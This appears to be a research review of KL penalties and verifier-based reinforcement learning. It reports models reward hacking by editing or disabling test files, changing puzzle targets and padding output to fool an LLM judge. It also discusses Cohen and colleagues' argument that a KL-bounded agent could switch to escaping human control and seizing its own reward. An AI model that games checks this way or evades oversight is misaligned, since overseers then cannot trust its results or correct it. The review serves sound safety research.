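A wrong answer becomes more likely when the fraction of prompts on which it passes exceeds the policy's pass rate. With a pass rate of 50%, training raises the probability of a wrong answer that passes on 48 of the 64 prompts and lowers the probability of one that passes on 16. The pass rate rises during training, so an answer can become more likely at first and less likely later. Other prompts have little effect on the probability of a correct answer, because most prompts have different correct answers.

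In a real network, the probabilities are unequal, and so are the effects of one prompt on another. Li and colleagues replace the fraction of prompts with the share of the model's probability of the wrong answer that falls on accepting prompts. They weight this share by how strongly updates on those prompts carry over. They describe this as one of several channels, and the other effects they measured were about as large, so the formula suggests a direction but doesn't predict the final result.

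The cleanest test of the explanation used a separate copy of the transformer for each prompt, with all copies starting from the same weights. Updates on one prompt could no longer affect another, and the number of prompts with the same wrong answer stopped mattering. When all 64 prompts had the same wrong answer, training separate copies reduced that answer's share by 9 percentage points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

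Whether the shared model ended above or below its inherited share depended heavily on the learning rate. These are the average percentage-point changes from the starting share of about 12.8% with the Adam optimizer.

| Learning rate | Each prompt has its own accepted wrong answer | All prompts share one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |

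At every learning rate in the table, the shared wrong answer did better than the separate ones, as it did with two other training methods wherever training converged. But small learning rates suppressed both kinds of error, and large ones amplified both. When all prompts shared a wrong answer, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003 led to almost the same verifier reward, so a developer watching only that reward would have had little warning that one of them produced mostly wrong answers.

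A KL penalty pulled the results back toward inheritance, which helps when training would otherwise amplify errors but hurts when it would otherwise remove them. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 eliminated the drop in errors and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Exact inheritance would have capped accuracy at about 87%, because 12.8% of the probability on passing answers would still have been on wrong ones.

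This is a very small model with planted errors and two-character answers, so a shared mistake is an identical string. In a language model, a shared mistake would more likely be a method, such as editing a test file, which can look different each time.

### Language models that inherit hacks and language models that amplify them

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found something close to inheritance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. The experiment compared rewards based on the original tests with rewards based on about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem, using five random seeds for each. The training setup was otherwise the same, with no KL penalty in either case.

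Many programs passed the original tests but failed the larger set, which inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. After 400 steps, the models trained with the two test sets did almost equally well on new problems. The model trained with the larger set led by 0.2 points, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs stayed at about the same level after the first few steps, and the model had produced the same wrong outputs before any reinforcement learning. Zhang thinks training selected errors the model already made, and sees no sign that the model learned to exploit the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

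Zhang checked all 2,821 of those programs from the first model and confirmed real bugs in only 48%. Problems in the tests themselves accounted for much of the remainder. Zhang limits the finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters over a short training run. No version had a KL penalty, so the finding doesn't show whether one would have helped.

Khalifa and colleagues saw the opposite. In their environment, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it submits its answer by editing two files, one containing the puzzle and the other the test. It can solve the puzzle by filling in an arithmetic expression, or cheat by changing the target or making the test accept anything. A separate check, not used in training, shows which it did.

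Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. In a second experiment, models that had not cheated were fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions before reinforcement learning. The solutions had been filtered to keep only those that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but cheating solutions pass too, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 that remained were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated more than 96% of the time.

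Filtering could explain some of this. On a puzzle that a model can't solve, cheating may account for nearly every pass, so a perfect filter would turn a small tendency to cheat into near-certainty on that puzzle. But Khalifa and colleagues report that some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously found, which filtering can't cause. These models amplified what they had learned from the demonstrations.

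Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct inherited its method of cheating from o4-mini's demonstrations. It almost always cheated by disabling the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without demonstrations, left the test alone and always changed the target to a number it could reach.

Moya and colleagues measured an even clearer departure from filtering. They gave Qwen2-0.5B the task of replacing digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that fail. If the model reproduced that mixture on every prompt, filtering out the failures would have left about 50% correct answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the model passed 99.4% of the time and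 was correct 2.2% of the time.

Li and colleagues suggest that these studies differ in how widely the hack works. The wrong programs in Zhang's study each pass the tests for a single problem, while disabling the test file works on every puzzle. The copied hint, which they don't discuss, also works on every prompt. They call their explanation a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the relevant quantity in a full-sized language model. Zhang's flat error rate doesn't fully fit the explanation either, since based on Li and colleagues' experiment, we would expect errors that pass on only one problem to decline.

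Whether a model learns to cheat depends on its initial tendency to cheat as well as on how widely the hack works. Khalifa and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B the contaminated demonstrations, and it almost never cheated afterward, although disabling the test would have worked just as well for it. When they varied the share of cheating demonstrations from 5% to 20% of a fixed set of 2,000, three smaller models started to cheat earlier at higher shares. The starting rate of hacks also mattered in a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues. Correctness rose throughout training if hacks began as 10% of the passing responses, rose and then fell if they began as 30%, and fell from the start if they began as 50%.

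Part of the reason is that ordinary policy-gradient updates favor whichever passing response is already more common. Li and colleagues show that, even for a single prompt with its own parameters, the log of the ratio between two passing responses' probabilities changes at a rate proportional to the difference between those probabilities. A hack at 2% becomes less likely relative to a correct answer at 8%, but on a prompt where the hack starts out more likely, the ratio shifts in its favor. The KL-regularized optimum does not have this tendency, which is another way the penalty can help or hurt depending on the starting point.

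### What verifier feedback can't reveal and audits can

Moya and colleagues ask whether developers could find the accepted errors by studying the training run. They assume developers have a complete record of every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient. The two-world comparison they used for KL penalties applies here too. Training produces the same record whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks, so an alarm based on the record must go off equally often in both cases.

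Even if we know that some accepted responses are hacks, we can't identify them from the record. Any accepted response could be correct or a hack, and both possibilities are consistent with everything in the record. Any method that labels the response from the record alone will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

The proofs concern what someone can establish from the record without any other knowledge of the task. But a person who sees the model disable a test in a transcript also knows that nobody wanted that, and much reward hacking is easy to recognize this way. The buggy programs in Zhang's study are harder to recognize because they look like honest attempts.

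An audit supplies the missing information by checking whether particular passing responses are correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training step. They compute the change in the weights that would make the audited hacks less likely, then remove the part that would affect the pass rate. Because every passing response is either correct or a hack, and the adjustment doesn't change the pass rate, any probability that hacks lose goes to correct responses.

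On the digit task, this raised accuracy on test prompts from 2.2% to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their guarantee doesn't cover the second result, because it requires the audits to cover every hack the model might produce. Auditing a quarter may have worked partly because a single trick accounts for the hacking on this task, so a modest sample is enough to reveal it. A model with many unrelated hacks would probably need more audits. The audit labels were also perfect, whereas human auditors would make mistakes.

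Which errors developers fix also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a verifier that each removed the same number of accepted errors. One removed a wrong answer that all prompts shared, and the other the wrong answers specific to each prompt. The first left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than the second, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. In all these runs, the verifier's own reward stayed at 97% or above. Li and colleagues recommend looking for accepted errors that the model already makes on many prompts.

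Some of this checking is possible before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The ranking of problems by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by how many false passes training later rewarded. If a policy inherits its errors from the reference policy, sampling the reference policy can show them in advance. This is less useful when training amplifies a hack that was too rare to appear in the sample.

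Demonstrations can also carry information about correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes VARL, which adds a learned reward for resembling human demonstrations to the verifier's reward. In the environment that Khalifa and colleagues built, ordinary training against the verifier quickly led to hacking. VARL produced very little hacking and nearly matched the accuracy of training on the true reward, even though 10% of the demonstrations were hacks. The method depends on mostly good demonstrations, and its developers don't claim that it will always prevent hacking.

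### How developers use the penalty, and why some drop it

Many developers have stopped using a KL penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples, though it says that the Kimi developers kept the penalty to stabilize training. The DAPO model in which the Qwen Pilot Team measured token-by-token changes was trained without a penalty. The usual argument for removing it is that reasoning training is supposed to change the model a great deal, and a penalty slows this down. *Right in the Right Way* reports that stronger penalties limited the gain in reward, while removing the penalty increased reward and moved the model further from human writing.

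Ackermann and colleagues' results show when this is a reasonable trade. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One used a fixed rule to compare the final answer with the true answer. The other was a grade from 1 to 5 given by a small language model. They also tested their alternative to KL, gradient regularization, which discourages policies whose reward changes sharply when the weights change slightly. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

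| | 0.5B, fixed rule | 1.5B, fixed rule | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty made no difference to the larger model and held the smaller one back. With the judge, the larger model collapsed unless it was trained with the penalty. Unregularized models fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The judge's scores are bounded, so this is severe reward hacking without a heavy tail, and the KL penalty clearly helped. The experiments used a single, untuned value of β, so a better value might have helped more.

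Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty in all four columns, but its theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, and text is discrete. The argument also doesn't rule out a broad, stable region where the reward is wrong. In Moya and colleagues' simulation, hacks still became more common under gradient regularization. Their impossibility result also applies to gradient regularization, because the method uses no information about correctness beyond what the verifier provides.

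Developers who keep a KL penalty use a range of strengths. Ackermann and colleagues tried values of β from 0.03 to 0.15 for training on preferences, and used 0.05 or no penalty for mathematics. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. If rewards span a range R, the limit on the density ratio is exp(R/β). The mathematics reward in that work had a range of 5, with up to 2 points for correctness and 3 for formatting, so at β = 0.05 the limit is about 10^43.

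Standard GRPO complicates this further by dividing each response's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, without scaling the penalty. For a verifier with pass rate a, the standard deviation is about √(a(1−a)), and dividing by it changes the update's direction in the same way as multiplying β by it. At a pass rate of 1%, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.01. The penalty is therefore weakest on problems the model almost always fails, where it produces the fewest legitimate solutions that could be reinforced instead of a hack. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without this division.

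Ackermann and colleagues also work out how much developers weaken the penalty when they periodically reset the reference to the current policy. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by exp(U/β) again, so after k stages

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{kU(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If each of k stages reaches its optimum and the reference is reset to the trained policy after each one, the result is the optimum for a single stage with penalty strength β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 are therefore equivalent to one at 0.06, which for a pass/fail reward raises the limit on the density ratio from 28 to about 17 million. Wrong answers that the grader accepts keep the same share of the passing answers through every stage. But if training falls short of the optimum and amplifies a hack during one stage, the reset makes the amplified rate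 part of the new reference, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy back toward the original reference.

In practice, resets did better than the equation suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Training with resets at β = 0.3 and without them at β = 0.06 reached similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the larger model scored the summaries from the run with resets considerably higher. Resets clearly improved results for three of four models and made almost no difference for the fourth. Gradually reducing β with a fixed reference recovered only part of the benefit. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to each stage settling in a region where the reward model is more accurate. This explanation concerns the path of training, so calculating the optimum could not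 confirm it.

In work on image generators, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out a drawback of inheritance in *GARDO*. If two good images earn the same reward but the reference policy rarely produces one of them, the trained policy will rarely produce it either. The same holds for an unusual but correct proof. They therefore reset the reference policy periodically and penalize only images with suspicious scores, meaning those that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. Penalizing about 10% of the images in each batch was enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments. Checking against the other reward models takes little compute, but it would miss any error that all three models share.

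## Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to the people it imitates

In language model training, the reference policy usually starts out as an imitator, a network trained to predict text that people wrote. Developers who rely on a KL penalty for safety often hope that a policy close to this network will also be close to the people it imitates, the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues, who defend KL as a way of keeping rare behavior rare, prove that even if the imitator is an ideal learner and the demonstrators are entirely trustworthy, a policy can stay within a modest KL budget and do things the demonstrators would never do.

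### Two small divergences and an infinite one

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule for ordinary distances that guarantees that two towns each within 5 km of a third are within 10 km of each other. Cohen and colleagues show this with a single yes-or-no action. In their example, the demonstrator never takes the action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. But the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action the demonstrator never takes. This remains true if 1% is replaced by any other probability above zero, so the two small divergences can be as small as we like.

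Training an imitator reduces KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which averages over what the demonstrator does, while the KL penalty, KL(policy‖imitator), averages over what the policy does. Suppose the imitator assigns a total probability of 1 in 22,000 to behavior the demonstrator never shows. This adds only 0.000045 nats to the imitator's training loss, which would be very hard to notice, yet a KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy produce that behavior every time.

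### How a Bayesian imitator learns

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized Bayesian imitator to test whether a better imitator would stop making this mistake. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrators choose their actions. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. Each also has a prior weight, and the weights sum to 1. After every observed action, the imitator multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

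Evidence can't distinguish between two hypotheses until their predictions differ. Suppose one hypothesis is that an accountant always files complete reports, and another is that she files complete reports until her office first moves and blank ones after that. Every report she files before any move fits both hypotheses equally well, so no number of these reports would change the ratio of their weights.

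The prior weights therefore matter a great deal in new situations. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n. Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a precise version of Occam's razor. The Kolmogorov complexity of a job, K, is the length of the shortest program that does it. Solomonoff induction describes a learner that favors simple explanations and never rules out a possibility without evidence, though no computer can carry it out exactly.

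The blank-report hypothesis is the ordinary one plus a few instructions. If those instructions take 20 bits, its weight is about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's until the office moves. An imitator with only these two hypotheses would file a blank first report after the move with a probability of about one in a million. If a policy always files blank reports after the move, the first one adds 20 ln 2 nats, or about 13.9, to the policy's KL divergence from the imitator. Later blank reports add nothing, because the imitator treats the policy's actions as if the accountant had taken them. The first blank report therefore rules out the ordinary hypothesis, and the imitator predicts that every later report will be blank.

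### Theorem 1

The general result concerns an agent with one long life and no resets. Trusted people choose the first k actions, and they need to be trusted only to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. The agent then takes over and tries to maximize a utility function U, such as the sum of its future rewards, under a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator. An event is anything a program can detect in the history so far, and one of the paper's examples is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

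Suppose an event E happens for the first time, after a history h. Let v be any value below the highest expected utility that the agent could then achieve, as judged by its own Bayesian model of the world. Theorem 1 guarantees that some policy π has an expected utility above v and a divergence from the imitator ξ of less than

$$\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats},\qquad \Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d.$$

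The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which in nats makes its bound about twice as large as the proof requires. K(U) is small for an agent that maximizes reward, because the rewards arrive among its observations and the program only has to add them up. The bound includes the third term because the program must search for a good policy and needs a target at which to stop. Cohen and colleagues find this term hard to interpret, but one can adjust v to make the product a simple number, perhaps at some loss of utility. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. It doesn't depend on the event, when it happens or how long the agent keeps acting.

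The proof works like the accountant example. Any hypothesis ν about the demonstrators has a modified version, ν′, which behaves exactly like ν until E happens and then follows the near-optimal policy. The modification adds at most Δ bits, so the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^-Δ times that of ν. Since E has never happened, ν and ν′ have made the same predictions, and this bound still holds after any amount of data. Together, the modified versions of all the hypotheses hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight, and after E they all make the same predictions. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of later actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's can't exceed Δ ln 2, however long the sequence is.

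The imitator may assign a probability close to 1 to the demonstrators behaving normally after E, and developers who sampled from it directly would almost always see normal behavior. But an optimizer built on the imitator would search for useful behavior to which the imitator assigns a small probability. The agent can copy the imitator exactly, using none of its divergence budget, until something simple and new happens, and then switch to that behavior.

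After switching, the agent acts near-optimally for U, and Cohen and colleagues rely on further assumptions to conclude that this behavior is harmful. They consider an agent that acts in the real world and could permanently secure the maximum reward by escaping human control and setting its own reward. In their setting, only unsafe strategies of this kind get close to the maximum. They call this setting fairly plausible and also assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy. Someone who rejects these assumptions can accept the theorem and still doubt that the policy it describes would be dangerous.

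The size of Δ also matters. The constant d may be small by the theory's standards, but even a remarkably short program for complete planning would take about 1,000 bits (125 bytes), which is 693 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set budgets of only 6 to 10 nats for short texts, so the theorem doesn't show that a dangerous policy exists within those budgets. But an agent that writes a million tokens could reach 1,000 nats at an average of 0.001 nats per token, so the result is most worrying for agents that act for a long time.

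### Why more demonstrations help slowly

The bound doesn't depend on k, the number of demonstrations. The theorem applies only to events that have never happened, so more data can help only by including simple events that hadn't happened before. Once the office has moved and the accountant has filed a complete report, the blank-report hypothesis is ruled out. The agent then has to wait for some other event, which may take more bits to describe.

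Proposition 2 shows that those descriptions get longer very slowly. As time passes, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses events of the form "It is now step T", each of which happens exactly once and takes little more to describe than T itself. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event of this kind still to come.

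That milestone might lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, which weakens the proposition in practice. But a similar result holds for milestones that arrive soon. There is a power of two between any step and twice that step, and its exponent is enough to describe it. After a million steps the next one is 2^20, whose exponent takes five bits to write. After a trillion steps it is 2^40, whose exponent takes six. So a millionfold increase in demonstrations raises the description length by about one bit, or 0.7 nats, ignoring a little overhead for marking where the number ends.

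Nobody expects a language model to change its behavior at step 2^40. Cohen and colleagues offer a more practical comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets but keep encountering road conditions the data doesn't cover.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To look for the same pattern in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from Mistral, wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The Mixtral base model was also the reference policy, so before training the agent wrote the kind of lines Mixtral would predict for a teacher.

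They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They then built a hard limit into the network. At each token, the agent chose what fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, and the program mixed the agent's preferred distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that produced that much divergence. The budget for a whole episode rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training.

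With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher sent an empty message, the student tended to send one back, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many more replies fit in the episode, and each one earned reward. The agent also changed the transcript from double to single spacing, which made room for still more. It used most of the divergence on the first few messages and the change of spacing. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the new spacing or for reliably empty replies, but agents with that budget still used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

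The experimenters also doubled the episode to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty messages made up about the same share of the teacher's turns as before, and with 20 nats they made up a larger share. Because the switch happens once, a longer conversation leaves more time after it.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the one with the better teacher, and also the one whose teacher was more complex or unpredictable.

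| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

The reported margins of error run from 2 to 5 percentage points, about what 300 comparisons per result would give. But they reflect variation between transcripts, not between training runs, and there were only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The experimenters discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable if the aim is to see what a well-optimized agent does, but the results then don't show how often training with a 10-nat budget produces a well-optimized agent.

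### What the experiment leaves open

Cohen and colleagues believe that their agent moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something the reference does less than once in about 22,000 episodes has a divergence from the reference of more than 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training had a teacher who, like the agent, kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent's divergence from the process that produced the training text was above 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral was not.

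Nobody has measured that larger divergence, and there is another possible explanation. Mixtral was trained on much more than careful transcripts of lessons, and the other text may well include empty forms, broken formatting and templates with a speaker's name followed by nothing. If a transcript already has several blank turns, another blank turn may be a good prediction of how the real text continues. Mixtral may therefore have correctly imitated sources that were not the attentive teachers a developer would have in mind. The KL limit fails to keep the teacher attentive under either explanation, but only the original one supports the theory of the uncertain imitator.

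Cohen and colleagues point out that the experiment also didn't test a premise of the theoretical argument. The theorem relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can find them by searching for high reward. Silence is simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but it would be just as simple if it earned nothing. The experiment therefore supports the claims that an imitator gives some probability to simple behavior its demonstrators don't show and that reinforcement learning can amplify that behavior. Both Mixtral and the training process were too weak to test whether an agent would exploit that probability to carry out a sophisticated plan.

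Real networks are also not Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction describes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it should make us wary of systems that come closer to it. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

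Some imitators have the opposite fault and are too certain in situations where they have no data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots, including a hand that opens a door. They trained neural networks to imitate expert movements by predicting a mean and a variance for each action. Away from the situations in the demonstrations, the variance collapsed toward zero and kept falling as training went on, when it should have grown to reflect the lack of data.

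An overconfident imitator makes the KL penalty extremely strict in unfamiliar situations. If the imitator and the policy both have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their means differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats. If both standard deviations are 0.01, the same difference gives 50 nats. The penalty then pulls the policy hard toward the imitator's guess, which is poor because no demonstration covered the situation. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They fixed it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, and training improved greatly.

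Their remedy is a well-calibrated imitator, which is uncertain about what the experts would do in a new situation, and this uncertainty weakens the penalty there. Theorem 1 relies on the same property. A weak penalty helps when the reward is accurate, as in their tasks, but is dangerous when the reward is wrong. Making the imitator more confident wouldn't solve the problem, because it would tie the policy to guesses that the demonstrators never endorsed. The results for robots may not carry over to language models, which choose among tokens instead of predicting a mean and a variance. A given language model could be overconfident about some new situations and uncertain about others.

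### An imitator that uses the lowest plausible probability

The proposed remedy, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), changes what the imitator does when its hypotheses disagree. Their pessimistic imitator keeps the hypotheses that are still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

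In this invented example, an assistant handles a message, and three hypotheses about its employer are still plausible. Their weights are in brackets.

| Next action | Hypothesis A (0.70) | Hypothesis B (0.25) | Hypothesis C (0.05) | Bayesian average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.735 | 0.50 |
| Forward it | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.20 |
| Delete it | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0 |
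| Ask for help | | | | | 0.30 |

Suppose hypothesis A is correct, so the employer never deletes messages. A policy that always deletes them diverges by only 4.6 nats from the Bayesian average, but infinitely from the pessimistic imitator.

A parameter α determines which hypotheses count as plausible. The imitator ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01 it keeps all three. With α = 0.1 it drops C, which would be a mistake if C were correct, and requests help 20% of the time instead of 30%. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the correct hypothesis stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

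While it stays there, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The log ratio of the policy to the imitator is therefore at least as large as the log ratio of the policy to the demonstrator, for every action. Averaging over the policy's actions gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{demonstrator}).$$

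A KL budget measured from the pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured from the demonstrators themselves. The modified hypotheses in the proof of Theorem 1 do not loosen this constraint, because adding a hypothesis to the plausible set can only lower the imitator's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". This removes the gap between the imitator and the demonstrators, but the budget still has all the weaknesses it would have if it were measured from a perfectly known demonstrator.

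### The cost of asking for help

A policy that never asks for help may be unable to stay within its KL budget. In the example, the pessimistic imitator's probabilities for the three actions add up to 0.70, so a policy that always acts has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.70), or 0.36 nats, per decision, even if it keeps the imitator's proportions. A hundred such decisions would add about 36 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally with a person available to take over.

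They expect requests for help to become rarer as the imitator learns. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions. The sum is finite, so the imitator can't go on asking at a constant rate forever. But the limit is enormous, because α has to be well below w and the bound grows with the cube of 1/α.

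Their toy example illustrates the gap between the bound and actual behavior. A travel agent chooses four features of a restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star, for each of three fussy clients. The imitator considers 531,441 hypotheses about her habits. A client quits after seeing clear evidence that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern. With α = 10^-14, and assuming equal initial weights on all the hypotheses, the bound on the sum is about 2 × 10^50. In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on three steps in eight, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

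Another of their theorems bounds the probability of a bad event within a fixed number of steps, in terms of how likely the event would have been with the demonstrator in charge. The bound goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but it rises with the number of steps. For the 32,768 steps of the toy example, the demonstrator's probability would have to be below roughly e^(−6 × 10^19) for the bound to fall below 1. The theorem proves that this kind of safety is possible in a world without resets, but it doesn't give a usable figure.

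The guarantees also require the correct hypothesis to be on the list, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that any computational model of a person will differ from the person. Developers would have to set α below a prior weight they don't know. Keeping track of every plausible program is far beyond any computer. Cohen and colleagues call a practical approximation an open problem and say that no state-of-the-art language model reflects the idea. They suggest an ensemble of networks as a possible step, but are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

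An ensemble could easily fail to do so, because networks trained on the same text may make the same mistakes. If ten networks each gave repeated silence a probability of about one in 22,000, the lowest of those probabilities would be about the same, and a KL divergence of 10 nats would still be enough to make silence certain.

### Attempts at a practical version

The closest practical method to the pessimistic imitator so far comes from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025), which combines several models when some may be untrustworthy. The method draws a response from one of the models at random and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely the response is under the other models. After R rejections, it gives no answer. In its most cautious setting, the acceptance probability is the lowest probability any model assigns to the response, divided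 by the average across all the models. Accepted responses then follow the minimum of the models' distributions, as in the pessimistic imitator, but the minimum is taken over whole responses instead of single actions.

The user doesn't need to know which models are safe, or even define unsafe output. In the most cautious setting, the combination's chance of an unsafe response is at most R times that of the safest model. If the safest model fails once in a billion responses and R is 10, the combination fails at most once in a hundred million. More generally, the user can choose how many models, s, to treat as safe, and the bound is R times the average risk of the safest s.

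Long text is the main obstacle. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as responses get longer. The token-by-token version has the same problem. If the plausible hypotheses disagree enough to create a 1% chance of asking at each token, the chance of finishing 1,000 tokens without asking is about 0.004%.

Their experiments avoided this difficulty. One used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources were the same ordinary image model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one, and with four rounds it always gave an answer. But with only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate reaches 12%, and they describe the experiment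 as a sanity check. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify unsafe models from their acceptance record and exclude them, and claims a controllable limit on risk.

The minimum of several models could also serve as the reference for a KL budget. By the same argument as before, the budget would be at least as strict as one measured from any single model in the group, including the most trustworthy. It would still not guarantee closeness to the people those models imitate.

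Other researchers have developed the idea of asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability and needs no Bayesian inference. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to earning high reward where some mistakes are permanent. The agent applies what it learns from a mentor to similar situations. Its number of questions and its total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than time, so their averages per time step fall toward zero. The method replaces a search over all programs with an assumption about which situations are similar. That assumption may be hard to justify for language, where changing one word can reverse the right answer.

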